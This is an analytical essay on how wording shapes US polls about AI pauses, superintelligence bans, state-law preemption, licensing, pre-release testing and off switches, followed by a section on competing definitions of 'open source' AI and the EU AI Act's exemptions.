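| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Advanced AI | When it is proven safe | None | 64% |
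| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | AI more powerful than any that exists | When research proves it safe | No regulation | 63% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | AI more powerful than any that exists | When research proves it safe | Guardrails | 21% |

The first four policies differ greatly in how they would end. A six-month pause ends on a known date. Congress could end Verasight's pause by passing a law. A pause until AI is proven safe could last forever, because nobody has agreed on what would count as proof. Yet support stays between 63% and 69%. One explanation is that people respond to the general idea of a halt and pay little attention to how it ends. Another is that differences in samples, dates and context happened to cancel out. Asking randomly assigned groups the same question with different end conditions would be an easy way to find out.

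Support for a ban depends on which AI systems it would cover. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 17% said that expert-level AI, which would match skilled professionals at a wide range of tasks, should never be developed, and another 40% wanted it halted until it was shown to be safe and controllable. For superhuman AI, which would far exceed the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, 30% said it should never be developed.

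The scope of a question can also change over time even if its wording doesn't. A ban on AI systems "more powerful than those currently in existence" would freeze the technology at a much higher level now than it would have in 2023. If a pollster repeated that question every year, a fall in support could mean that people had become less worried or that they thought the newest systems were already too powerful for a ban to help. A fixed description, such as "AI that outperforms humans at most tasks", avoids this problem but leaves respondents to decide whether such systems already exist.

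CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. This finding and the polls in which two-thirds supported a pause can both be true, because someone can support a six-month pause as a way to slow development and still oppose stopping it. "Stop" suggests that development won't start again, while "pause" suggests that it will. A preference for slowing over stopping doesn't show whether a voter would support a pause until AI is proven safe, because that depends on how long they expect the proof to take.

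Other pollsters have asked about the pace of AI without naming a policy. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% said too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly and 16% weren't sure. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from September in which 64% said too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. Those answers add up to 99%, so few or no respondents gave an answer like "not sure". The polls are about seven months apart, but the comparison suggests that people without a firm view mostly say the pace is right or too slow when they have to choose.

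People can agree that AI is developing too fast and still oppose a pause because China might not join it, which is President Trump's argument against slowing down. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that Fox News put a version of this choice to registered voters. About eight in ten preferred a careful approach that would manage risks, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The rivalry with China evidently didn't deter most of them from choosing caution. But "careful" is an easy word to support, and Fox News didn't specify what a careful approach would require people to give up.

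### A bill with three parts

Asking about a real bill avoids some of this vagueness, but most bills contain several policies. Senator Bernie Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the text with Representative Greg Casar later that month. The bill would ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the ban would be permanent, while Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that the pause would last until new federal safety rules are in place.

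Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal after the announcement but before its text came out. The news site Common Dreams reports that 68% supported temporarily pausing advanced AI development and permanently prohibiting superintelligent programs, while 25% were opposed. Support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans.

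That 68% comes from a single question about two policies. Someone who wants a pause but doubts a permanent ban has to accept or reject both, as does someone who would ban superintelligence but let other work continue. If respondents say yes only when they like both parts, each part has at least 68% support. If they say yes when they like either one, support for each could be much lower.

The Bryson Gillette figures suggest that the permanent ban is the part with weaker support. When respondents could choose between never developing superhuman AI and waiting until it was safe, only 30% chose never. The two polls aren't strictly comparable, since one sampled all adults and the other sampled likely voters a year later, but citing the 68% as support for a permanent ban would still be a mistake. The 68% is also weak evidence of support for the new department, which Common Dreams doesn't mention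 when it describes the proposal alongside the result.

A poll can still reasonably ask about the whole package, because members of Congress will have to vote on it as a whole. But to find out which part people like, a pollster could describe the ban to one random group, the pause to another, the department to a third and the full bill to a fourth.

People also dispute what the ban would cover. Common Dreams describes the target as AI that can surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut it down, which sounds like a future technology. The sponsors argued for the ban in similar terms, and the headline of Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) quotes a warning that superintelligence "could kill countless numbers of people". But the bill would also outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits. The magazine Reason argued in November 2026 that the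 bill would criminalise AI that exists today.

The disagreement is over the list of precursor traits. If current models have some of them, Reason's objection is serious, because voters who agreed to prohibit "superintelligent programs" weren't thinking of software they already use. Supporters of the bill could answer that a ban has to cover the warning signs, since a law that applied only once superintelligence existed would come too late. The bill's text is consistent with both arguments. Neither side can use the 68% to show that the public accepts the broader version unless respondents knew about the precursor traits. In November, Casar called a narrower ban a priority for the next Congress. It would cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

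### "Moratorium" and the laws of the states

"AI moratorium" can mean a pause on AI development, which would slow the technology down, or a pause on state AI laws, which would make development easier. *Instead of Listening to Americans*, by the advocacy group Demand Progress, uses the phrase "Sen. Cruz's previous AI moratorium" for a Republican proposal that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate rejected it in 2025. Demand Progress campaigned against this proposal, but a reader who knew only the phrase might conclude that the group had opposed a pause on AI development.

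"Moratorium" has a third use, for data centres. Some local governments have passed moratoriums on building them, and Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced an AI Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026. Supporting one kind of moratorium doesn't commit a politician to another. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that when Axios asked possible presidential candidates about Sanders's idea of halting AI technology, Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed to her data-centre bill and declined to comment on the idea itself. If a poll found majority support for "an AI moratorium", readers would need the rest of the question to know which kind respondents supported.

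Polls on the state-law moratorium have generally described it without using the word "moratorium". *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (Toscano and Bailey, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey by YouGov and the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, which asked 763 voters about "legislation that would block states from regulating AI for ten years". The proposal had 18% support, with 55% opposed and 27% unsure. When the Institute for Family Studies (2025) asked in November about blocking state regulation through the annual defence bill, 19% were in favour and 57% were against.

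Adding a reason to the question changed the answers more. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports a 2025 survey of 1,022 voters by Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online. Among Republicans, 50% opposed the ban on state AI laws and 31% supported it. But 68% of Republicans agreed that Congress should not prohibit state rules on AI and technology because doing so could weaken protections for children. The second question covered a wider range of laws and included an argument, so the 18-point difference is an example of emphasis framing. The second question is also hard to answer for anyone who opposes the prohibition for a different reason.

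"Block" and "prohibit" accurately describe what preemption does to states, but they emphasize what states would lose. Supporters of preemption prefer to talk about what the country would gain. In November 2025, Trump called for a single federal standard in place of a "patchwork" of state regimes. A pollster on that side might ask whether the United States should have one national standard for AI or a patchwork of fifty different laws. "Patchwork" makes the existing arrangement sound accidental, and few people would choose that option.

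Neither "national standard" nor "block states from regulating AI" is a neutral description of every proposal. The 2025 moratorium would have suspended state laws without replacing them with federal rules, so calling it a "national standard" would have been inaccurate. For a bill that does set federal rules, "block states from regulating AI" omits those rules. A fair question would specify which state laws would stop applying and what, if anything, would replace them.

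Opinion looks different when the question is who should be in charge. In early 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) asked 1,330 adults who should take the lead on rules for AI. Fifty-two percent chose the federal government and 15% the states, while 33% weren't sure. This result is compatible with the 55% from the Institute for Family Studies, because people can want the federal government to lead and still object to Congress forbidding states to act, particularly while it has passed no comprehensive law of its own. Advocates of preemption could still cite the Annenberg result as support, and opponents could cite the Institute's.

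The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a June survey in which 16% of voters thought states should not be allowed to regulate AI, 20% thought states should be allowed to set their own rules, and 50% thought they should be allowed to do so until Congress passes federal legislation. The institute added the last two groups and reported that 70% wanted states to keep some authority. Someone who favours preemption could instead add the 50% to the 16% and report that 66% would accept an end to state regulation once a federal law exists. Both sums are correct, but the middle option doesn't specify whether a federal law would replace all state rules or only those that conflict with it, which is the main thing the two sides disagree about.

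## What do people support when they support licensing, testing or guardrails?

In one poll, most voters preferred "guardrails" to a temporary ban. Those guardrails would require companies to build in safety measures, but not to get approval before releasing a model. Other pollsters have used the same word for policies that would let the government keep a model off the market. The clearest way to tell such policies apart is to ask what each one prohibits developers from doing and who could permit it.

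### Who can say no

Under licensing, the authority can refuse a developer permission, attach conditions to it or withdraw it later. Registration only requires the developer to tell the authority what it is doing. Drivers usually deal with both. Almost anyone who fills in the form can register a car, but only people who pass a test get a licence to drive.

Under mandatory standards, a developer can release a model without permission, but risks a fine or a lawsuit if the model breaks the rules. Under voluntary review, the developer can choose whether to let the government test a model, and can release it either way.

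"Pre-release testing" is more ambiguous. A law might require a company to run its own tests but let it decide whether to release the model, or it might require the model to pass someone else's tests before release, which amounts to a licence for the model.

| Policy | What a developer may not do | Who can stop a release in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Train or release a covered model without permission | The licensing authority |
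| Tests a model must pass | Release a model that has not passed | Whoever runs the tests |
| Tests the developer must run | Release a model before testing it | Only the developer, once it has run the tests |
| Mandatory standards | Release a model that breaks the rules | Usually nobody, though penalties may follow |
| Registration | Train or release a covered model without notice | Nobody, once the developer has given notice |
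| Voluntary review | Nothing | Only the developer |

"Guardrails" can refer to any row of this table. Carnegie California (2025) surveyed 1,601 Californians and found support for a joint effort by government, industry, universities and civil society to develop guardrails. Respondents also wanted the government to make companies test their most advanced systems and explain in detail how they would prevent harm. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% supported making companies disclose their safety tests, and 89% supported independent review before deployment. A smaller majority, 80%, supported letting the federal government block a risky system, which is the only one of these policies that clearly gives the government a veto.

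The term "regulation" is just as broad. In early 2026, 65% of respondents told the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) that the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. Someone who wants warning labels on fake videos and someone who wants to license every large model could both give that answer. Gallup found majority support for three compatible arrangements: government regulation, rules agreed among companies, and testing by independent experts.

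### Eight questions about federal oversight

In its June 2026 survey, the AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Support ranged from 59% to 78%.

| Oversight policy | Alternative offered | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies must build in safety and security measures | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Companies must test their most powerful models before release | None | 71% | 13% |
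| The government reviews models more actively before release | A focus on helping companies develop AI quickly | 69% | 19% |
| The government creates a formal review, like the one for new drugs | Companies mostly test their own models | 68% | 20% |
| Companies must submit models for government review | Companies may choose to submit them | 65% | 22% |
| The White House creates a formal review before release | None | 65% | 19% |
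| The government sets standards and checks compliance | Companies set standards and check themselves | 62% | 24% |
| Government experts test models for national security risks | None | 59% | 23% |

The questions behind this range proposed different policies, although the institute attributes the range to "how the question is framed". For example, 71% of respondents supported requiring companies to run tests, while 59% supported testing by government experts. Respondents may have cared who did the testing. Required company testing was supported by 72% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans, but government testing was supported by 65% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats. Some Democrats who favour testing in general may not have trusted experts working for the Trump administration.

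The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. In the AI Policy Institute's published questionnaire, the question with the lowest support comes first of the eight and the two with the highest support come last. Before reaching those two, respondents had read several times that AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The institute published no comparison of randomly assigned groups who saw the same policy under different names, such as a "licence" and a "safety review", so these results can't isolate the effect of wording.

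Oversight still won by a wide margin in all eight questions, even though most gave respondents a reason to oppose it. That is good evidence that most voters want the federal government to do more than leave safety to companies, but much weaker evidence that they support licensing. None of the questions explicitly gave the government the power to block a model's release. The comparison with new drugs implies such a power, since American drug companies need approval to sell a new medicine, but respondents had to infer this.

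### The off switch

The most popular policy in the survey was a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems. 86% agreed that there should be one, 6% disagreed and 9% weren't sure. The institute asked about it in one of three agree-or-disagree questions on keeping AI under control, and all three drew more support than any of the eight oversight questions.

Acquiescence probably accounts for some of the difference. All three statements called for more control over AI, so acquiescence would have increased the majority for each. The institute could have estimated the size of this effect by showing a random half of respondents the opposite statement, that developers should be free to release powerful systems without an off switch.

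The AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) provides a rough comparison. It polled 1,000 Californians on parts of a state AI safety bill, including a requirement that developers be able to shut down their models in an emergency. Of those polled, 73% supported this requirement, 6% opposed it and 20% weren't sure. Opposition was the same as in 2026, so the 13-point difference in support came almost entirely from people who were unsure. Agreeing may have been easier than admitting uncertainty, but "off switch" is also easier to understand than "emergency shutdown capabilities", and two years of news about AI separated the polls.

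The institute acknowledges that its question did not specify a shutdown mechanism. Its report describes controls on the chips that run AI, on access to a model after release, and on the power and network connections of data centres. The question also did not say who could use the switch. If only the developer could use it, the rule would be an ordinary safety standard, but if the government could use it against the developer's wishes, the rule would be more like the power to revoke a licence. The word "guaranteed" also matters, because if no one can guarantee that a powerful system will shut down, a law requiring that guarantee would ban the system, and most of the same voters preferred guardrails to a ban.

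### Arguments on both sides

For *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland had 1,202 American adults read background on AI and then consider a series of proposals, most of them with arguments for and against, before answering.

The most detailed part of the proposal concerned AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical cover. The government, or a third party it approved, would test each new program for legal compliance, security and bias. A program that failed "would not be approved for general use". The proposal would forbid releasing a product without permission, although it never used the word "licence".

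Respondents rated five arguments for this proposal and five against. Between 77% and 84% found each supporting argument convincing, compared with 59% to 69% for each opposing argument. The most successful objection was that federal bureaucrats would gain too much power and could build their own political bias into the tests. At the end, 79% favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it.

| Proposal | Favour | Oppose |
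|---|---|---|
| Labels on publicly shared deepfakes | 80% | 20% |
| No deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 80% | 20% |
| Tests that decision-making AI must pass before use | 79% | 20% |
| Government audits of decision-making AI already in use | 78% | 23% |
| Disclosure of training data when the government asks | 74% | 26% |
| A treaty against weapons that fire without a human decision | 74% | 26% |

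At least 43% of people found both sides persuasive, since 83% were convinced by the first argument for testing and 60% by the first argument against it. Some of them presumably weighed two good points, while others may have called any reasonable-sounding paragraph convincing. In the end, 79% supported the proposal, but only 70% rated it above 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable". At least nine percentage points of the support therefore came from people who thought the proposal tolerable at best.

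The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that experts from each side reviewed the material for accuracy and balance. But for the testing proposal, a supporting argument always came first, and the proposal compared the tests to those for new drugs. One opposing argument was that AI programs are "nothing like new drugs", which disputed a comparison respondents had already read in the proposal. Respondents also had no "not sure" option. Even so, 79% support after five objections is stronger evidence than a similar result from a poll that mentions none. The result doesn't necessarily apply to frontier models, because checking a loan program for bias is a better-defined task than finding everything a general-purpose model could do.

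### Purposes and costs

People's preferences may depend less on the rule itself than on its purpose. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) tested this with 14,239 adults in seven countries, including the United States and China. Each participant compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing or in war. The proposals varied at random in their purpose ("people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI"), author (government authorities or technology firms) and level (national or international).

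Proposals aimed at safety were 12 percentage points more likely to win than those aimed at innovation, about four times the effect of either the author or the level. The 12 points understate the preference, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of pairs, so purpose couldn't affect those choices. The whole effect came from the other 57%, where the gap must have been about 12 ÷ 0.57 = 21 points. In those pairs, safety beat innovation roughly 60% to 40%.

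The international experiment found a clear preference for safety, but hardly a consensus. When the AI Policy Institute asked about safety review and AI opportunity, 78% of respondents who chose a side chose safety. The institute's safety option listed cyberattacks, biological weapons and nuclear attacks, while the international experiment described each purpose in only a few words. The mix of countries probably isn't the main reason for the difference, since Americans were among the participants with the strongest preference for safety. Inattention doesn't seem to be either, because although about 39% of participants failed a demanding attention check, the results were only slightly stronger among those who passed.

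American participants also preferred rules written by government authorities to rules written by technology firms, but had no clear preference between national and international regulation. None of the proposals stated what a developer would have to do. The experiment therefore shows that people like regulation better when its stated purpose is safety, which gives politicians a reason to describe almost any rule as a safety measure.

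Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI governance, tested whether people still support principles for AI when a question includes the trade-offs. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* reports that 2,036 people took part in January and February 2026. They rated 20 principles for a good future with AI, rated them again with trade-offs stated, and then chose between competing principles.

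Mentioning a drawback made little difference to support. According to Fathom's *AI Governance*, 86% of respondents still considered it important to verify that AI is trustworthy "even if it slows innovation", and 87% considered accountability important even if it created liability risks for companies. Respondents could accept these drawbacks easily, since few of them run an AI company. People can also call two things important without saying which they would give up.

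Respondents were more evenly divided when they had to choose between policies. About 90% thought it important to verify that AI products for children were safe before use, but Fathom found the public split between requiring that verification before launch and allowing faster release with continued monitoring. That choice is close to the central question about licensing. Similarly, 83% wanted to slow the development of artificial general intelligence until people understood the risks better, but support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% when it meant that the United States would give up some control.

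### The dispute over licensing

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI projects above a certain level of capability and be able to take a licence away from a company that broke its safety standards. Later that year, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system run by an independent body. Congress didn't enact a licensing system, and the White House relied instead on companies' voluntary commitments to test their models.

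Supporters of licensing compare AI with medicines and aircraft. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, and an aircraft manufacturer needs its design approved before airlines can carry passengers in the plane. In both cases the company has to produce the evidence, so the public doesn't have to wait for deaths to reveal a problem. The comparison is weaker for testing. A drug trial measures the effects of one substance on one illness, while a general-purpose model has millions of uses, and experts don't agree on what would prove it safe. Without a good test, a licensing authority might approve dangerous models or block harmless ones.

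Opponents often call licensing "regulatory capture", which means that a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. If an application cost $2 million, it would add 2% to the cost of a $100 million model but double the cost of a $2 million one, so large companies could afford a rule that kept smaller competitors out. The regulator would also need technical advice, which might come from the same large companies. So when the head of a leading AI company calls for licensing, critics suspect he wants protection from competitors.

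The usual reply is that a law can exempt small developers, and Altman told the senators that he didn't want to slow down startups. Critics can answer that a future agency might lower the threshold. Altman's motive doesn't show whether the charge is right, because a company can sincerely fear its technology and also benefit from a barrier to entry. It is more useful to ask which companies would pay under a particular bill and who would write the tests.

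California's SB 1047, introduced in 2024, would have required developers to test for catastrophic risks and take precautions, but not to get a licence. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and the state's attorney general could have sued their developers. The American Prospect reported that OpenAI and Google opposed the bill. So did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup funder Y Combinator, which presented themselves as defenders of "little tech" although both had invested in OpenAI. OpenAI and Google's opposition suggests that the bill didn't favour the largest companies. But it doesn't refute the wider charge that large companies support regulation to keep out competitors, since a company might welcome a licence that does this and still oppose a law that exposes it to lawsuits.

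Companies can also influence a regulator by weakening the rules. Anthropic asked for changes to California's SB 1047, and after legislators had made many of them, it wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". In the AI Policy Institute's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes*, its director accused the company of trying to "water it down". People who want strict rules and people who want few can both complain that AI companies are writing the law.

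### Four polls on one bill

Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 each produced polls in which the public agreed with them. The California Chamber of Commerce publicised one in which only 28% supported the bill. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) includes the question. A month later, *Registered Voter Omnibus* (Economic Security Project Action, 2024) found 78% support in a national sample. Economic Security Project Action co-sponsored the bill.

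The AI Policy Institute wrote the questions for the most informative poll with Dean Ball, a researcher who was sceptical of regulating AI, after critics had objected to the institute's earlier polls. The institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports 62% support for the bill among 1,018 likely California voters.

| Poll in 2024 | How the question described the bill | Arguments in the question | Support | Oppose |
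|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July | Companies developing advanced AI must run safety tests and are liable for catastrophes if they neglect precautions | Both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | A new agency determines how companies can develop AI models, and small startups could face fines of tens of millions of dollars | Opponents only | 28% | 46% |
| AI Policy Institute with Ball, September | Developers of large models must adopt safety protocols and audits, a new state board regulates the models, and the attorney general can sue | Both sides | 62% | 25% |
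| Economic Security Project Action, September | Companies building the most powerful systems must test them and add "reasonable safeguards" against catastrophic harm | None, but the description gives examples of the harm | 78% | 12% |

Rosenblatt's question made the bill sound more like a licensing system than it was. It said small startups would be fined if they didn't carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". The American Prospect pointed out that the bill's $100 million threshold was higher than the estimated training cost of any known model. Just before this question, respondents had read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called it a "push poll", meaning a question designed to persuade people rather than measure their views. The Chamber replied that the question came from the bill's own language on penalties,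 which supports the mention of fines but not the claim that small startups would pay them.

A pollster could have presented the case against SB 1047 without that claim. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) objected that the bill's requirements were premature and would duplicate federal work. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) found that opponents had misdescribed several provisions, including which developers the bill covered and how far its "kill switch" requirement reached.

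The supporters' questions had faults too. Economic Security Project Action's poll gave no argument against the bill and asked about "reasonable" safeguards against biological weapons, which few people oppose. It also found that 80% wanted Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill and 20% wanted him to reject it, but respondents couldn't answer "not sure". When the AI Policy Institute had asked Californians about this in July, 52% said he should sign, 14% said he should veto it, and 34% weren't sure. Among those with a view, the July split was 79% to 21%, almost the same as in the later poll, but the later poll couldn't show how many people had no view.

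The joint poll was arguably the fairest, because a critic of the bill helped write it. Its wording included the new board, the possibility of lawsuits, and the argument that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source developers. Support was still more than twice the opposition. On a separate question about the fear of concentrated power, 54% were more worried about bad actors using AI and 31% about the power of large technology companies. Mentioning a new regulator evidently didn't make the bill unpopular. Something else in Rosenblatt's question must have done so, such as the mention of startups, bureaucrats or lost jobs, but we can't tell which from the poll.

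### Review before release in 2026

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. A year later he signed a law that requires developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk, and New York passed a similar one in December 2025. Neither law requires a company to get permission before releasing a model. In September 2026, Newsom signed two bills that set up a framework for independent auditing of AI. The public may accept independent auditors more readily than officials, since 71% of Fathom's respondents trusted independent experts to handle AI safeguards, compared with 51% for federal agencies and 37% for elected officials. Fathom has an interest in that result. Its *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)* describes such bodies as a key part of Fathom's work on governance.

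By June 2026, the federal government was considering review before release, and the AI Policy Institute told its respondents about three approaches. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office, had agreements with several major companies to test their most advanced models. White House officials were considering an executive order to create a more formal review. A bill in Congress would require companies to test their most powerful models themselves. In its questions, the institute attributed the comparison with new drugs to government officials, so an argument for licensing was now being used for a "review".

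Voters preferred required review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, though only 50% of those aged 18 to 34 chose required review. Voters weren't told what would happen if the reviewers found a serious danger. A week later, Verasight asked about that situation, and 80% supported letting the government block the release. But its question covered only risks that had already been found. A licensing authority would often have to decide while experts still disagreed about whether a risk existed, and would sometimes hold back a harmless model to avoid approving a dangerous one.

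## What does “open source” mean for an AI model, and who gains from each meaning?

Safety review before release matters most for AI models that the public can download, because a developer can't recall the copies if someone later finds a danger. Many companies call these models "open source". The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998, rejects that label for some of the best-known ones, including Meta's Llama models. The European Union uses a third meaning, which determines who is exempt from some of its rules.

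### What a developer can release

A large language model consists mainly of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a computer adjusts during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware and fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data. The developer can also publish the training data and the code that prepared the data and trained the model. A licence then specifies what recipients may do with whatever the developer has published. (This kind of licence is a permission from the owner, unlike the government licences that some people want AI developers to need.)

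A model has "open weights" if its developer has published the weights, even if everything else stays secret. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) explains that users can adapt such a model but can't fully study it, since they don't know how it came to behave as it does.

The meaning of "open source" for software doesn't settle how much more a model's developer should publish. Programmers change a program by editing its source code, so the software definition requires developers to provide that code. A model has no exact equivalent of source code. People usually change a model by adjusting its weights, although nobody can read weights as a programmer reads code. The training data shapes everything the model learns, but few people who want to change a model can afford to retrain it from scratch.

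### A label designed to lose old associations

"Open source" itself replaced another label. Programmers who shared their code used to call it "free software", meaning that users were free to change it. Christine Peterson recalls in *How I coined the term 'open source'* that newcomers thought "free" referred to the price. In February 1998, when she ran the Foresight Institute, a think tank concerned with nanotechnology and AI, she suggested the new term to avoid this confusion.

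She writes that the old label's political connotations were not the problem. But the Open Source Initiative (2006) writes in its history that the people at the meeting wanted to distinguish their approach from a "philosophically- and politically-focused label". Both accounts may be accurate, since the people who adopted the term may have had different motives. Another participant, commenting on Peterson's article, remembered thinking that "open source" was "ideologically neutral" and "perfect for our propaganda needs".

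Peterson's ally Todd Anderson introduced the term by using it in a conversation about something else, and a few minutes later another person used it without seeming to notice. That April, organisers announced a "Freeware Summit" of leading programmers. A week after it took place, people were calling it the "Open Source Summit". Peterson believes the name helped the idea spread among businesses. The renaming was close to pure equivalence framing, because the software and its licences stayed the same. But Netscape was releasing its browser's code at the same time, which also attracted businesses, so we can't tell from this history how much the name contributed.

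### The definition for AI

The Open Source Initiative released its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024, after two years of work. Under this definition, an AI system is open source if anyone may use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make those freedoms practical, the developer must publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

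Developers can provide "data information" without sharing all the training data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts training data into four classes. Developers must share data they can legally pass on freely. For data that is publicly viewable, or that others can obtain from a third party (sometimes for a fee), they must explain where to get it. If they can't share the data at all, as with private medical records, they must describe it in detail.

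Some critics want developers to release all of the training data. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) summarises these critics' argument that data functions like source code because the weights encode statistical patterns derived from it. Without the data, outsiders can't reproduce the model exactly or check the developer's description. BigDATAwire (2024) called the lack of a requirement to release the data a gap "that eventually will need to be filled". Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* argues that the open-source perspective is a good start but can't fully resolve the question of data, which also concerns fields such as education and culture.

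The Open Source Initiative replies that requiring the release of all training data would limit open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data. Under the existing rule, a hospital could use the description of another hospital's private records to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. Volunteers who helped draft the definition also judged that someone modifying a system needs the code for training and data processing more than the data.

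That reply is more convincing about modifying a model than about studying one. A researcher who wants to know whether a model memorised a particular document needs the document itself, not a description of it. The two sides rank the four freedoms differently, but both trace their view to open-source software and accept its authority. This dispute therefore fits Gallie's idea of an essentially contested concept better than most arguments over AI labels do.

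Companies that want a looser definition have more practical reasons. SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that Meta faced lawsuits over copyrighted material in its training data, so publishing the details could help the plaintiffs. A company can also argue that most users want the weights and would never retrain a model, even if it released more. The definition may still change. In November 2026, the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) announced that the organisation had held the first of a series of gatherings to discuss its future.

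### Two models against the definition

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research non-profit, released Olmo 3.1 that December. People can download the weights of both.

| What the definition requires | Llama 4 | Olmo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters on free terms | Published under Meta's own restrictive licence | Published under the Apache 2.0 licence, which the Open Source Initiative approves |
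| Complete code on free terms | No, the same restrictive licence covers the code | Yes |
| Detailed information about training data | A general description | The data itself, with documentation |
| Use for any purpose without permission | No, some companies must ask Meta, and a policy limits uses | Yes |
| Freedom to share modified versions | Only on Meta's terms, including rules on naming | Yes |

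The entries on data come from the European Open Source AI Index, a database that compares how much developers disclose. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* adds that Ai2 released the code, training logs and intermediate versions of the Olmo 3 models.

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) would fail the test even if Meta published all its data. A company whose products had more than 700 million users in the month before Llama 4's release must request permission, which Meta may refuse "in its sole discretion". A start-up that reached a billion users later would keep its rights. The clause therefore restricts a few companies that were already very large, some of which compete with Meta.

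Fortune (2023) noted the same threshold in the licence for Llama 2, a model that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had announced with the words "Open source drives innovation". That licence also barred people from using Llama 2 to improve other language models. The Llama 4 licence allows this, but the name of any improved model they distribute must begin with "Llama". Meta also does not license Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to people or companies based in the European Union, though they may use products that contain those models.

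In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative accused Meta of confusing "open source" with "resources available to some users under some conditions". It repeated the charge for Llama 3 in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, noting that the licence also violates its older definition of open source software. Its complaint therefore doesn't depend on the contested rule about training data.

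The Open Source Initiative doesn't certify models, but volunteers who tested the new definition judged that an earlier version of Olmo passed and Llama 2 failed. The difference affects what researchers can study. Because Ai2 publishes Olmo's data and intermediate versions, researchers could insert new facts into the training data and see when the model memorised or forgot them.

Few developers publish that much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data details the definition requires. Applied strictly, the label would exclude most models that people call open source.

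### Openwashing and its legal reward

Openwashing means calling a model open or open source while withholding important parts or permissions. Critics worry that companies do this to influence regulators as well as customers. The EU's AI Act gives companies a reason to do so because it exempts some open-source models from certain requirements.

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documents for regulators, give information to companies that build on the models, and appoint a representative if they are outside the EU. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that developers of free and open-source models are exempt from these three duties. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than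 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The Act has a separate exemption for open-source AI systems, but *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) notes that this exemption doesn't cover high-risk systems.

Calling a model open source isn't enough to qualify it for the exemption. In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) ruled out licences that forbid commercial use or require additional permission above a certain number of users. Llama 4's licence has the second restriction, so it doesn't qualify. A developer seeking the exemption also can't make money from access to the model, for example by hosting it exclusively on a website that shows advertisements.

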